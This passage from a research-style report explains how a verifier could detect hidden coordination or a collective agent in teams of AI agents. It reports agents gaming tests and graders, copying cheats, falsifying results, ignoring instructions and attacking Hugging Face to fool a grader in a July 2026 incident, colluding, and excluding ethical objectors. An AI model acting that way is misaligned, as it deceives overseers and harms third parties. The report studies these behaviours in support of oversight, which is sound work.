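The main experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, agents received only the rules and a suggested search strategy. In the second condition, each agent also had a persona, such as a quantum computing engineer. In the third, agents had personas and an instruction to think about what the others might guess. One agent in this third condition explained that "my 8 will help cover the lower part safely" if another agent chose 9 or 10.

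The instruction did not significantly change how often groups succeeded, but it changed how they behaved. I₃ was clearly positive with the instruction (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴) and indistinguishable from zero in the other two conditions. Agents given the instruction also differed more consistently from one another. But G₃ was about zero, so triples predicted the group's next error no better than their best pairs did. Riedl concludes that the agents mostly coordinated by aligning with the shared feedback, which produces redundant information.

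As a result, the pair-synergy test flagged the fewest groups in the condition with the most stable coordination. The ranking also depended on the analysis (see table). The p-values come from a test of whether the typical pair-synergy score is above zero.

| Analysis of pair synergy | Plain | Persona | Persona and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with p < 0.05, two categories | 37% | 44% | 18% |
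| p-value, three categories, steady trends removed | 0.0004 | 0.000003 | 0.991 |
| p-value, three categories, simple programs subtracted | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |

Riedl regards the last row as the stricter test. A verifier who chose the analysis after seeing the results could have supported either conclusion about the instruction. This matters for the billing team because copies of one model that behave identically can carry only redundant information, so a collective agent made of them might show no synergy.

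Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with both did better (p = 0.014). Riedl suggests that redundancy keeps the agents working towards the same goal, while synergy comes from their different roles.

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups per condition. The p-values combine all three conditions:

| Model | Success, plain | Success, with instruction | Pair synergy, combined p | Whole-group score, combined p |
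|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 5.5% | < 0.001 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 61% | < 0.001 | 0.015 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 71% | < 0.001 | 0.662 |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 58% | < 0.001 | 0.0002 |

Most groups using the smallest model kept alternating between guessing too high and too low. Qwen3 agents got stuck in loops of reasoning about one another, so Riedl told them to repeat their last guess if they re-evaluated it more than once. Gemini groups succeeded most often, but the combined whole-group test found no structure in them. A different version of the test did find structure in the Gemini groups with personas, both with and without the instruction.

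### What a score shows about one team

On the whole-group test, only about 3.5% of the 600 main groups had a p-value below 0.05, although chance alone would produce about 5%. But when Riedl pooled all the groups using Fisher's method, which adds up −2 ln p over the groups, the p-value was below 10⁻¹⁶. Both results can be correct. If all 600 groups had p = 0.25, none would be significant alone, but the pooled p-value would be below 10⁻¹⁶, because chance alone would spread the p-values evenly between 0 and 1.

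The pooled result is therefore evidence about groups of this kind, not about any particular group. A verifier with one record of the billing team could conclude very little from a p-value of 0.25. The verifier could pool many runs of the same team, but Fisher's method requires independent runs. Riedl's groups shared nothing, while the billing team carries its notes file and repository from one job to the next, so the verifier would have to start every run from the same saved copy.

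A negative whole-group score is even less informative. Suppose the group's current error carries 0.8 bits about its next error, and each of ten agents carries the same 0.1 bits. The score subtracts those 0.1 bits ten times, giving 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2. *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by adding back the nine extra subtractions, which gives 0.7. In recordings of ten fish swimming in a school, the correction raised the average score from −0.01 to 0.98, so the original measure had missed visible group behaviour.

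A positive score is stronger evidence. *Greater than the parts* (2021), a review of the theory, explains that such measures can establish emergence under any definition of redundancy. Emergence here means that the whole predicts its own future in a way that no single part does.

Tests of pairs and triples can also miss larger groupings. Suppose four workers each record a random 0 or 1, and the team skips the fraud check when the sum is odd. Knowing any three of the numbers does not help predict whether the sum is odd, so tests of single workers, pairs and triples would find nothing. The whole-group score can detect groupings of any size, but only if they affect the outcome the verifier chose as V. If V were the time each release took, and skipping the check hardly changed that time, the score would miss this pattern too.

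### Coordination without a hidden goal

Sas and colleagues also tested a well-known simulation of flocking, in which ten birds follow three rules: fly towards the centre of the flock, avoid the nearest neighbour and match the direction of nearby birds. After the correction, even a rigid, circling flock scored 0.66, up from −1.39. The programmer wrote the rules and no bird acts for the sake of the flock, so a high score does not require a goal.

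The company usually wants the billing team's workers to coordinate. The release worker should wait for the review worker, so a test of their records should find a strong link. The verifier should therefore compare the team with simulated workers that only follow their instructions, which is the same baseline as in the test for a collective agent.

Any extra coordination still needs an explanation. *Colosseum* (2026), a method for auditing collusion, starts with a group of agents and an objective that would benefit the group at the expense of the team. It compares the weight the agents' prompts give this objective with the weight implied by their conversations and actions. This can reveal collusion that no prompt requested, as well as collusion that agents attempt without affecting the outcome. The auditor has to name the objective first, as in the tests of a single component.

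Riedl and Rosas warn that synergy in a record does not show what caused it. To find the cause, the verifier has to change something and see whether the workers adapt, as in the causal-abstraction test of a collective agent. In *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose another measure, a team's performance divided by that of one agent with the same budget. This ratio measures how much collaboration helps, not whether the team has hidden structure.

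### The cost of looking everywhere

Nine components form 502 groups of two or more, including 36 pairs and 84 triples. If the verifier tested all 502 groups of an uncoordinated team at p < 0.05, about 25 tests would give false alarms. The simplest solution is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. The threshold becomes 0.05/502, or about 0.0001, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less.

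A stricter threshold requires more data. The last column of the table shows how much more the verifier would need to keep an 80% chance of detecting a given pattern, assuming that scores roughly follow a bell curve.

| What the verifier tests | Tests | Expected false alarms at 0.05 | Corrected threshold | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group, chosen beforehand | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1× |
| All pairs of nine | 36 | 1.8 | 0.0014 | 2.4× |
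| All triples of nine | 84 | 4.2 | 0.0006 | 2.7× |
| All groups of nine | 502 | 25 | 0.0001 | 3.4× |
| All triples of 1,200 | 287 million | 14 million | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8.2× |

Testing more groups requires only slightly more data but much more computation. With 200 shuffled copies, the p-value cannot fall below 0.005, so no group could meet the threshold for 502 tests. The verifier would need about 10,000 copies for each group. To test every triple among 1,200 agents, about as many as took part in the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, the verifier would need about 5.7 billion copies per test.

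The verifier can save most of this work by shuffling the whole team's record at once. For each shuffled copy, they score every group on a common scale and keep only the highest score. If the highest score in the real record is higher than those from 95% of the copies, the team as a whole fails the test. With 200 copies, the verifier computes about 100,000 scores for the billing team and 58 billion for the triples of 1,200 agents. Testing the triples would still leave out every larger group, and 1,200 agents form about 10³⁶¹ groups.

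Rose and colleagues ask one question, whether any group is colluding, and compare two ways to answer it. Each group gets a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better collusion explains the data than honest work does. The verifier can use the highest ratio or the average. If one group of the 502 has a ratio of 1,000 and the rest have 1, the highest is 1,000 and the average is 3.0. If 100 groups have a ratio of 20 and the rest have 1, the highest is 20 but the average is 4.8. The average is therefore better suited to weak evidence spread over many overlapping groups.

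Repeated checks create the same problem, since a company that tests its team every week will eventually get a false alarm. Rose and colleagues describe a solution that works like a series of bets. The verifier starts with a total of 1 and each week multiplies it by a number based on that week's p-value, such as 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the total by 5, 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and 1 halves it. If the verifier raises an alarm only when the total reaches 20, the chance of ever raising a false one is at most 5%. Starting from 1, two weeks with p = 0.01 would be enough to raise the alarm. Each p-value must be valid given everything that happened in earlier weeks, which again is hard to ensure for a team with a shared notes file.

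### Choosing which groups to test

A verifier who can't test every group can start with those that could do the most harm according to capability closure, and with workers that share a private channel or would all benefit from skipping the same check. The verifier should either list these groups before looking at the records, or use half of the runs to find suspicious groups and the other half to test them. With five groups, the corrected threshold is 0.01 instead of 0.0001.

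The verifier can also combine components with similar jobs. If it treats the nine billing components as four units, for planning, building, checking and releasing, there are only 11 groups of two or more units to test. Four sources are also few enough for a full decomposition. But the tests cannot detect coordination between workers in the same unit, such as the test and review workers.

### A test on real agents

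Murtuza (2026), in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, applied a shuffling test to a real incident. In mid-2026, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI models used a small German wiki as a message board to pass answers to one another. Murtuza counted the pairs of edits made to the same page within 24 hours by two different agents, then shuffled the agents' names to find how many such pairs to expect by chance.

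The first version of the test would have given a "significant" result for any data, so its p = 0.0005 was not evidence of coordination. Murtuza's program had already removed every pair in which both edits came from the same agent, so all 2,286,667 remaining pairs were by different agents. Murtuza noticed the mistake only because the two totals were identical.

In the corrected test, different agents made 24,052 of 27,162 pairs of edits (88.6%). This was significantly fewer than chance would produce, because agents often edited the same page several times in a row. Many agents were coordinating despite this result, and the overall count mostly measured something other than coordination. Of all the edits, 31.6% contained messages of the kind that agents used to relay information, which Murtuza confirmed by reading a sample.

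A verifier should therefore read the workers' messages, files and tool calls as well as count them. Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026), in *Conversable Complexity*, recommend combining several such sources, because agents' accounts of what they are doing can be deceptive or incomplete. Riedl and Rosas also advise researchers to run their programs first on cases with known answers, such as exclusive-or. For the billing team, the verifier could add the blank-line signal to a copy of the workers' notes and check that the test detects it, then remove the signal and check that the test no longer reports one.

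## Comparing a team of agents with a single agent

When a verifier finds unexpected coordination in the billing team's records, one useful step toward finding the cause is to give the whole job to a single copy of the same model and compare the results. If the single agent also skips the fraud check, the cause is probably the model or the task. If only the team skips it, the cause is something about the team, but not necessarily a hidden sub-agent.

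The comparison works only if the team and the single agent differ as little as possible. The single agent needs the same model and tools as the team, and every instruction that the workers receive. The verifier should also score goals such as fast releases and few fraudulent payments separately, because a team may do better than the single agent on one and worse on the other.

### AI consultants and software teams

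Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 tasks. In ten, the AI system wrote a proposal for a business client. Each drew on a real case in which a US federal agency had acted against a company. For example, a request to raise a regional bank's profits drew on a lender's settlement over discriminatory loans. In the other two, the system wrote a program to recommend news articles and a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In every task, doing harm could bring better business results.

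A language model graded the proposals from 1 to 7 on business value and on ethics. The ethics scale came from the published principles Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow. To make the comparison fairer, Shen and colleagues gave the single agent a list of the team's roles and asked it to simulate a discussion among them before writing.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams' proposals scored 0.55 higher on business value and 0.48 lower on ethics than the single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1. A verifier who averaged the two scores would have concluded that the teams did slightly better overall.

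Refusals explained about 22% of the ethics gap. A single agent more often refused to write the proposal, which earned it a perfect ethics score. In the teams, agents willing to continue stopped emailing those that refused, so the final proposal rarely included a refusal. Excluding refusals reduced the gap from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the seven-point scale.

The grader might also have rewarded cautious wording. As a check, people rated 74 proposals on what would happen if someone carried them out, without knowing whether a team or a single agent had written each one. They gave the teams' proposals an average of 0.38 and the single agents' 0.72, compared with 0.42 and 0.85 from the language model. The raters were members of the public, not ethicists, and their scores correlated only moderately with the model's (0.57), but they also rated the teams' proposals worse.

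The transcripts suggest two causes. The first is that constraints disappeared when a manager split up the task. The second is that agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did not raise ethical concerns, while those with broad roles did. In the news task, 30 of 50 single agents combined a language model's predictions with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for unverified sources, while 37 of 50 teams relied on a language model alone.

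The other cause is that agents that noticed a problem failed to correct the others. In the consultancies, some agents ignored emails about ethics and then left the senders off later emails. In one run of the news task, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced algorithm but approved the strategy without comment.

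Dropping the objectors from the emails looks a little like a group protecting its goal, but each agent may just have been writing to whoever was helping with its part. A verifier could test this by sending every email to every agent and checking whether the willing agents find another way to exclude the objectors.

The ethics gap also depended on the model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, it fell from 0.48 to 0.05 on the consultancy tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 on the sepsis task, but stayed at 0.14 on the news task. GPT-4.1 showed no consistent gap because its single agents also scored badly on ethics. So a company that changes its model would have to repeat the comparison.

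### Diffusion of responsibility

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the causes in *Aligning AI Teams*. Their software team is structured like the billing team, with one manager and eight coders that all run on the same model. The manager divides the job into eight parts. The coders share a workspace but can't message one another.

In their version of the sepsis task, the team receives 400 patient records and writes a program that decides which of 100 new patients to treat. Treating a patient costs $4,000, sending one home costs $500, and a missed case of sepsis is fatal. The team has to catch at least 95% of the cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less. Since 28 of the new patients have sepsis, catching 95% of them means treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of

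(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445

At an average cost of $1,000, the program could treat only 14 patients and would miss at least half of the cases. No program can meet both goals, so the result shows which goal the team prioritized.

Srinivasan and colleagues ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five Anthropic models. They used two kinds of single agent. One received only the task, and the other also received two sentences telling it that it was responsible for the safety of the system it built. They needed the second kind because some of the remedies they tested added similar wording to the team's instructions, and that wording alone might have helped.

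The table shows how much lower the teams' safety scores were than those of the single agent that received only the task. In the sepsis task, the score is the percentage of cases caught. In the news task, it is the percentage of recommended articles that are not misinformation.

| Model | Gap on sepsis task (points) | Gap on news task (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about −1 | between −12 and −17 |
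| Claude Opus 4.1 | about −5 | between −12 and −17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 | between −12 and −17 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 | between −12 and −17 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about −59 | −3 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A company therefore cannot predict a team's behaviour from tests of a single agent, or from how the same team did on another task. The smallest gaps may be due to chance. If scores typically varied by 20 points between runs, the margin of error with 30 runs of each arrangement would be

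1.96 × 20 × √(2/30) ≈ 10 points

which is larger than the gaps for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1 on the sepsis task.

Srinivasan and colleagues propose diffusion of responsibility as the main explanation, meaning that group members tend to leave a problem to somebody else. In the sepsis task, it could be that no agent runs the finished program on real data, so none sees that it misses cases. Or an agent could see the missed cases but do nothing because the fault lies outside its own part of the job.

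A language model read the transcripts of every run and recorded whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. If these three steps explain the gap, teams and single agents that took the same steps should have similar safety scores. The table shows how far each arrangement outscored the ordinary team, in points, as the analysis takes more of the steps into account:

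| Arrangement | No steps | Testing | Testing and noticing | All three steps | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 18.4 | 16.8 | 3.9 | 84% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 19.7 | 18.2 | 6.4 | 76% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 10.4 | 9.9 | 3.2 | 74% |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 15.3 | 15.4 | 14.4 | 6% |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 25.5 | 24.2 | 12.0 | 62% |

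For the single agent, most of the fall comes in the last step, from 16.8 to 3.9 points. The teams therefore seem to have done worse mainly because they did not try to fix the harm, and less because they failed to notice it. However, nobody assigned the three steps at random, so they could be signs of a more careful run instead of the cause of a better score. The model that read the transcripts also knew the result of each run beforehand, although it had to quote evidence for every judgement. In the news task, the three steps consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

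The remedies provide stronger evidence, because the researchers chose which teams received them. A safety lead is a coder who is responsible for the whole system's safety and may change any file. A safety document, which the manager writes before dividing up the job, states the system's safety goals. Together they brought the teams back into the single agents' range on the sepsis task. They also closed most of the gap on the news task, although teams using Opus 4.6 remained 8 points behind.

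Other remedies were less reliable. Telling all eight coders that they were personally responsible for the system's safety did not consistently help. Neither did reviews by other agents, even when the reviewers' instructions emphasised safety. Shen and colleagues had noticed that reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work without checking it against their own.

The billing company could try the same remedy and make one worker responsible for the fraud check. If the team then keeps running the check, each worker had probably assumed it was someone else's job. If the workers were acting as one agent to keep releases moving, they would probably look for a way around that worker, just as they found ways around the manager's rules.

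### Changing the order of the agents

The arrangement of a team can also affect its decisions even when the agents stay the same. Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a team's safety depends on how its agents interact, not on how large or well aligned the models are. They had four agents decide on 5,760 invented credit applications. The agents ran on the same model, with the roles of regulator, data scientist, risk manager and consumer advocate. In one arrangement, the agents spoke in turn and the last one decided. Bajaj and colleagues tried all 24 possible orders.

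With a small model, Llama 3B, the team approved between 67% and more than 95% of applications, depending on the order in which the agents spoke. With models of 70 billion parameters or more, approval rates still varied by at least 14 percentage points. The paper gives larger figures elsewhere, 59 points for the small model and at least 21 for the large ones. Approvals were lowest when the risk manager spoke first and highest when the data scientist did.

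The larger models' agents agreed with one another more than 99.9% of the time and almost never corrected an earlier mistake, so the three later agents added very little. Each agent may just have trusted the one before it, but a verifier might mistake their close agreement for a shared goal.

In another arrangement, the four agents decided separately and a fifth combined their views. Llama 3B then approved 95% of applicants with low credit scores and 100% of the rest. Approval rates were nearly equal across social groups because almost everyone was approved. A verifier who measured only fairness would have given this team a good score, which is another reason to measure each goal separately.

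The evidence does not support Bajaj and colleagues' full claim. The near-universal approval occurred with the 3-billion-parameter model but not with a 70-billion-parameter version, so model size matters. Srinivasan and colleagues used the same arrangement for all five models, yet the gap on the sepsis task ranged from 1 to 59 points. When Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consultancies with different sizes, roles and connections, the arrangement had little effect on the gap. The verifier therefore has to test the exact combination of model and arrangement that the company uses.

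Changing the order in which agents speak is still an easy test for any team that decides in turn. If one billing worker has a hidden goal, it should push decisions in the same direction whenever it speaks. If the decision instead follows whoever speaks first, the later workers are probably deferring to an early opinion.

### How cheating spreads

Vaid's experiments, in which 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, also show how easily a comparison can go wrong. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test, much like the billing worker's. It was instructed not to write code to satisfy particular tests, and to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. Agents in teams could also read their teammates' submitted code, with a label showing whether each submission had been accepted.

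In the first round this record was empty, but 33% of the team members cheated, compared with 7% of agents working alone. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests. When single agents received the sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When team members had an empty record and did not receive the sentence, 4 of 68 cheated. A researcher who had not given both arrangements the same instructions would have wrongly attributed the difference to working in a team.

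Seeing a cheat also led some agents to cheat. Agents copied the same code far more often when the record labelled it as accepted than when it labelled it as rejected. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added to say that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Cheating still spread even though an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated.

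The copying has two likely causes. Agents may have taken a cheat's acceptance as permission, which would explain why the label mattered so much. The cheat also showed agents how to pass a faulty test that every correct solution failed, which would explain why many copied even a rejected cheat. In a related experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing only teammates' failed honest attempts, while none did after seeing an empty record.

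Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents were always honest. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of other agents that cheated reached 30% after three more rounds. When they warned their neighbours about the faulty test, it reached 12%. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2%.

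The timing of a warning mattered. When the record had no labels, a single warning in a team chat cut the number of agents that cheated from 54 to 18 of 84. Once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

The habit of cheating lasted only in some conditions. In the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. Behavior also differed between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, while most agents running the main OpenAI model copied the cheat.

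A cheat that spreads like this is a simple example of Christiano's concern that a group may come to favour whatever its members copy most readily. But it does not appear to be a hidden sub-agent, because the agents copied a useful method and there is no sign that they cheated in order to make others cheat. A message from the cheater recommending the cheat did not change how often others copied it. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they show more about how cheating spreads than about how often it starts.

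A less controlled case comes from Google DeepMind. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), a group of research agents had correctly solved 37 of 71 mathematics problems when one of them found a flaw in the automatic grader. The exploit spread through the agents' shared library of results in 27 minutes, and the group "solved" the other 34 problems. About 9% of the agents ignored their instructions and took actions such as using the exploit, and another 5% hesitated before joining in. But 24% refused to cheat and took steps such as warning the others. If the whole group had a single goal, we would expect the 34 false solutions but not the refusals.

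### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a set of computer-security tasks, and about 1,200 of them worked together. This group exchanged messages through an internal service, and about 700 of its members joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. At OpenAI's invitation, two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at the company investigating.

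Wijk and colleagues had to work out who had said what, when and why. They reconstructed the events in four steps:

1. **Recovering the messages.** The agents' message board contained about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of larger files. The investigators pieced these together into about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages.
2. **Finding the authors.** OpenAI provided about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' private reasoning. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and found the exact action that had produced 93 of them. They found a likely source for six more.
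3. **Dating the actions.** The transcripts did not give a time for each action. The investigators looked for moments when an agent had seen a clock, then estimated the times in between. When they tested this on about 139,000 known times, half of the estimates were within 12 seconds.
4. **Sorting the behaviour.** A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, searched all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as helping other agents without any benefit or trying to deceive people.

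OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. These covered only about 30% of the relevant activity, and the investigators could not tell from them how sophisticated the coordination was. The later transcripts came from a simple search for agents that had used the message board, and the agents in them had produced well over 95% of its traffic. A verifier who collects only the records that look suspicious may miss most of what a group is doing.

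Even in the fuller set, about 7% of the transcripts contained results that agents had falsified, although all the cases found were small tests. The investigators could not read millions of words themselves, so they relied on a model, which made mistakes that they sometimes took a long time to notice. About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on the same model. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it had lied to them, but could not rule this out.

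### What the agents were trying to do

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of errors in the benchmark. They worked out how to produce the right answers without solving the tasks, but wrongly believed that an automatic grader would read their transcripts and disqualify them. So they looked for a way to fool the grader that would work for every agent. They attacked Hugging Face as part of this search, hoping to find information about the grader there.

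The investigators had a language model list the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the tasks, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or login details | 66 |
| Exploring to see what turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
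| Resetting the program that the agent had to attack in its task | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60 of the agents, the main motive seemed to be understanding the grader. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

The agents were organised, but not always well. One acted as a coordinator and gave out about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work traceable to it. The agents also developed rules for pausing or vetoing one another's plans. One agent announced a countdown and waited for objections before replacing a missing shared file. Another allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a riskier plan and went ahead when it received none.

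### Did they form a collective agent?

Several facts fit the idea of a collective agent. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack joined the attack. Agents freely shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and the investigators saw no free-riding. Some agents even ran experiments for the group to their own detriment. We would expect much of this behavior from a single agent that wanted to fool the grader.

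A shared incentive would also explain most of this behavior. All the agents believed they faced the same grader, so each could benefit from whatever the group learned about it. A shared incentive doesn't explain as well why some agents ran experiments to their own disadvantage, but many of them believed they had already been disqualified. One had a large budget left but reasoned that its own prospects were perhaps "already near zero", so it had little to lose. The agent that first proposed one such experiment withdrew from it minutes before submitting its own task, because it judged the risk to its score greater than the benefit. A member of a tightly unified group would have given more weight to the benefit for the others.

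Training is another possible explanation. One OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained the agents to work with other agents in certain cases. An agent trained this way might accept an assignment from an unfamiliar agent even if the group has no goal of its own.

The agents on the message board were also not a random sample. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless already looking for a way to cheat. This could make the group's influence look stronger than it was. Suppose that 1,000 of 20,000 agents were already determined to cheat and 90% of them found the board, while only 1% of the other 19,000 did. The board would then have 900 agents determined to cheat and 190 others, so 83% of its members would have been determined to cheat before any agent on the board influenced another.

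A matched comparison could separate these explanations, but nobody has made one. The investigators studied only agents that had used the message board, not similar agents with impossible tasks that never found it. They also couldn't run the adaptation test, because OpenAI had deactivated the model that about 95% of the agents used. A useful experiment would give such an agent a task it could solve and ask it to risk failing that task to help the group. An agent that cooperates only for its own benefit should refuse, while a member of a collective agent should accept if the others would gain more than it loses.

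The group does not seem to have depended on particular members. OpenAI erased an earlier message board on 6 July, and agents in new runs had started another by 8 July, with no messages left from the first. We would expect this if the same model, given the same impossible tasks, tends to look for help. The new board is weaker evidence for a lasting group agent, because nothing connected the two groups except their models and circumstances.

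"Collective agent" therefore fits the incident as a rough description, but the evidence for a goal beyond the agents' shared incentive is weak. A verifier could reject a claim that the system was free of unintended goals without settling whether such a goal existed, because individual agents were already trying to cheat. The question matters more for choosing a remedy. Correcting the impossible tasks might be enough if the cause was a shared incentive, but agents that valued the group's success for its own sake might find another project to work on together.

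### Rival explanations

Suppose the billing team skips the fraud check, but a single agent doing the whole job runs it. The table lists five explanations and a test for each. The verifier should start every test from the same saved copy of the team and make one change at a time, because more than one explanation may be true. For example, a worker might copy a shortcut from a teammate and keep using it because it brings a reward.

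| Explanation | Why the team skips the check | What the verifier changes | Result that favours this explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped constraint | Nobody's ticket mentions the check | Makes one worker responsible for it | The team runs the check, and nobody looks for a way around it |
| Imitation | One worker skipped it and the others copied | Removes the example from the records and restarts the workers, then shows the example to a single agent | The restarted team runs the check, and the single agent starts skipping it |
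| Shared incentive | Each worker gets credit for fast releases | Removes each worker's own credit, but leaves the benefit to the team | The workers stop skipping the check |
| Planted objective | Somebody gave one worker the aim of weakening the check | Replaces that worker with a clean copy and moves the original to another team | The problem disappears from the first team and appears in the second |
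| Collective agent | The workers act together to keep releases moving | Blocks one way of skipping the check, then removes the block and makes the check fast | Other workers find a new way to skip it, but stop once it no longer delays releases, even without any personal credit at stake |

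## Where inspection cannot settle the question

The verifier can choose between these explanations only after seeing the team skip the fraud check. If nothing has gone wrong yet, the verifier has to show that there is no hidden sub-agent, and inspection may not be able to do that. Some limits on inspection are proven, some are conjectured, and others are practical obstacles that better tools might remove.

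### Showing that a program does nothing else

Yudkowsky called one practical obstacle the "X and only X" problem. Suppose a company asks an AI system for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions, too many to try, but anyone can test whether the program solves a few thousand of them. A program that also used the computer's memory chips to send mobile-phone signals would still pass every test.

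A test for whether a program does X, in this case solving the cube, compares its output with a known standard. A test for whether it does "only X" would have to cover every other thing the program might do, including things nobody has thought of. Training has the same problem, because a developer can turn the test for X into a score to train on but has no simple score for "only X". Yudkowsky expected this to give careless developers an advantage, and thought difficulties of this kind could easily add two years to a careful project.

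Christiano traced the problem to learned goals, since training an agent for X can leave it pursuing some other result Y as well. He proposed to deal with this in two steps:

1. **Recognise a bad action.** A smarter overseer with some insight into the agent's thinking should be able to tell that an action has the side effect Y. This is the informed oversight described earlier.
2. **Find the situations in which the agent would act badly.** Alternatively, the developer could prove that there are none, or understand the agent's internals well enough to see why there are none.

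The first step could catch the phone signals if the program sent them during a test. The second would look for a date or a cube position that triggers them. Christiano considered both steps hard, and he also needed amplification to supply the smarter overseer. He wrote that he would largely accept that his approach was doomed if somebody convinced him that either step was impossible. Neither he nor Yudkowsky offered a proof that the steps were possible or impossible.

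### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given property. The only exceptions are trivial properties, which either all such functions have or none do. As the online introduction *Rice's Theorem* points out, this means that no fully general procedure can check whether code is free of bugs.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), explains how the proof applies to safety. Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program will ever publish customer records. Take a harmless program P, and write a new program that runs P and then publishes the records. The new program publishes them only if P finishes, so the checker would also reveal whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved that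 no procedure can determine whether a program finishes for every program.

The theorem covers only properties of what a program does. Some properties of how a program is written can be checked. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the example of whether a program's description has at most 100 states, which anyone can check by counting. The theorem does apply to goal-directedness in the behavioural sense used here, because that is a property of what a program does. Hubinger and colleagues' stricter definition concerns internal search, which the theorem does not directly cover, but nobody has a reliable way to check for that either.

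Alfonseca and colleagues concluded that nobody can ensure the safety of a superintelligent system. CSER replied that their theorem rules out a single procedure for all programs, but not a proof about a particular program. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict, and engineers have proved that a whole operating system was correctly implemented. *Design, Implement and Verify* adds that developers work out why a program does what they want while they write it, rather than starting with an arbitrary program and then asking what it does. A commenter on that paper gives the example of a calculator that adds correctly only if some unrelated program never finishes. It may be impossible to tell whether that calculator works, but nobody would build one that way.

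Alfonseca and colleagues had partly anticipated this reply by assuming that a superintelligent system might run arbitrary programs as part of its work. CSER answered that developers could build the system not to do so. Coding agents such as the billing workers are closer to the assumption, since they write and run programs. A time limit on those programs would help. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes designing AI systems so that they always stop after a finite number of steps. If every program that a worker runs has to stop within ten minutes, the verifier can find out what it does with a given input by running it for ten minutes in a sealed copy of the system. The verifier would still have to do this for every input, and the time limit would not prevent harm that happens quickly, such as a program publishing customer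 records in under a second.

Strictly speaking, Rice's theorem does not apply to any real computer, because a machine with finite memory must eventually stop or repeat itself. But even 300 bits of memory have 2³⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The limit in practice is therefore the amount of computation. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) collects several results on this:

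- For a common kind of neural network, verifying even simple properties is NP-complete, so no method is known that is fast in every case.
- For a simplified version of the transformer, the design behind language models, it is EXPSPACE-complete. In the worst case, the memory required grows exponentially with the size of the problem.
- Monitoring a system while it runs does not avoid the problem, because for sufficiently general systems nobody can always decide whether the next action will cause harm.

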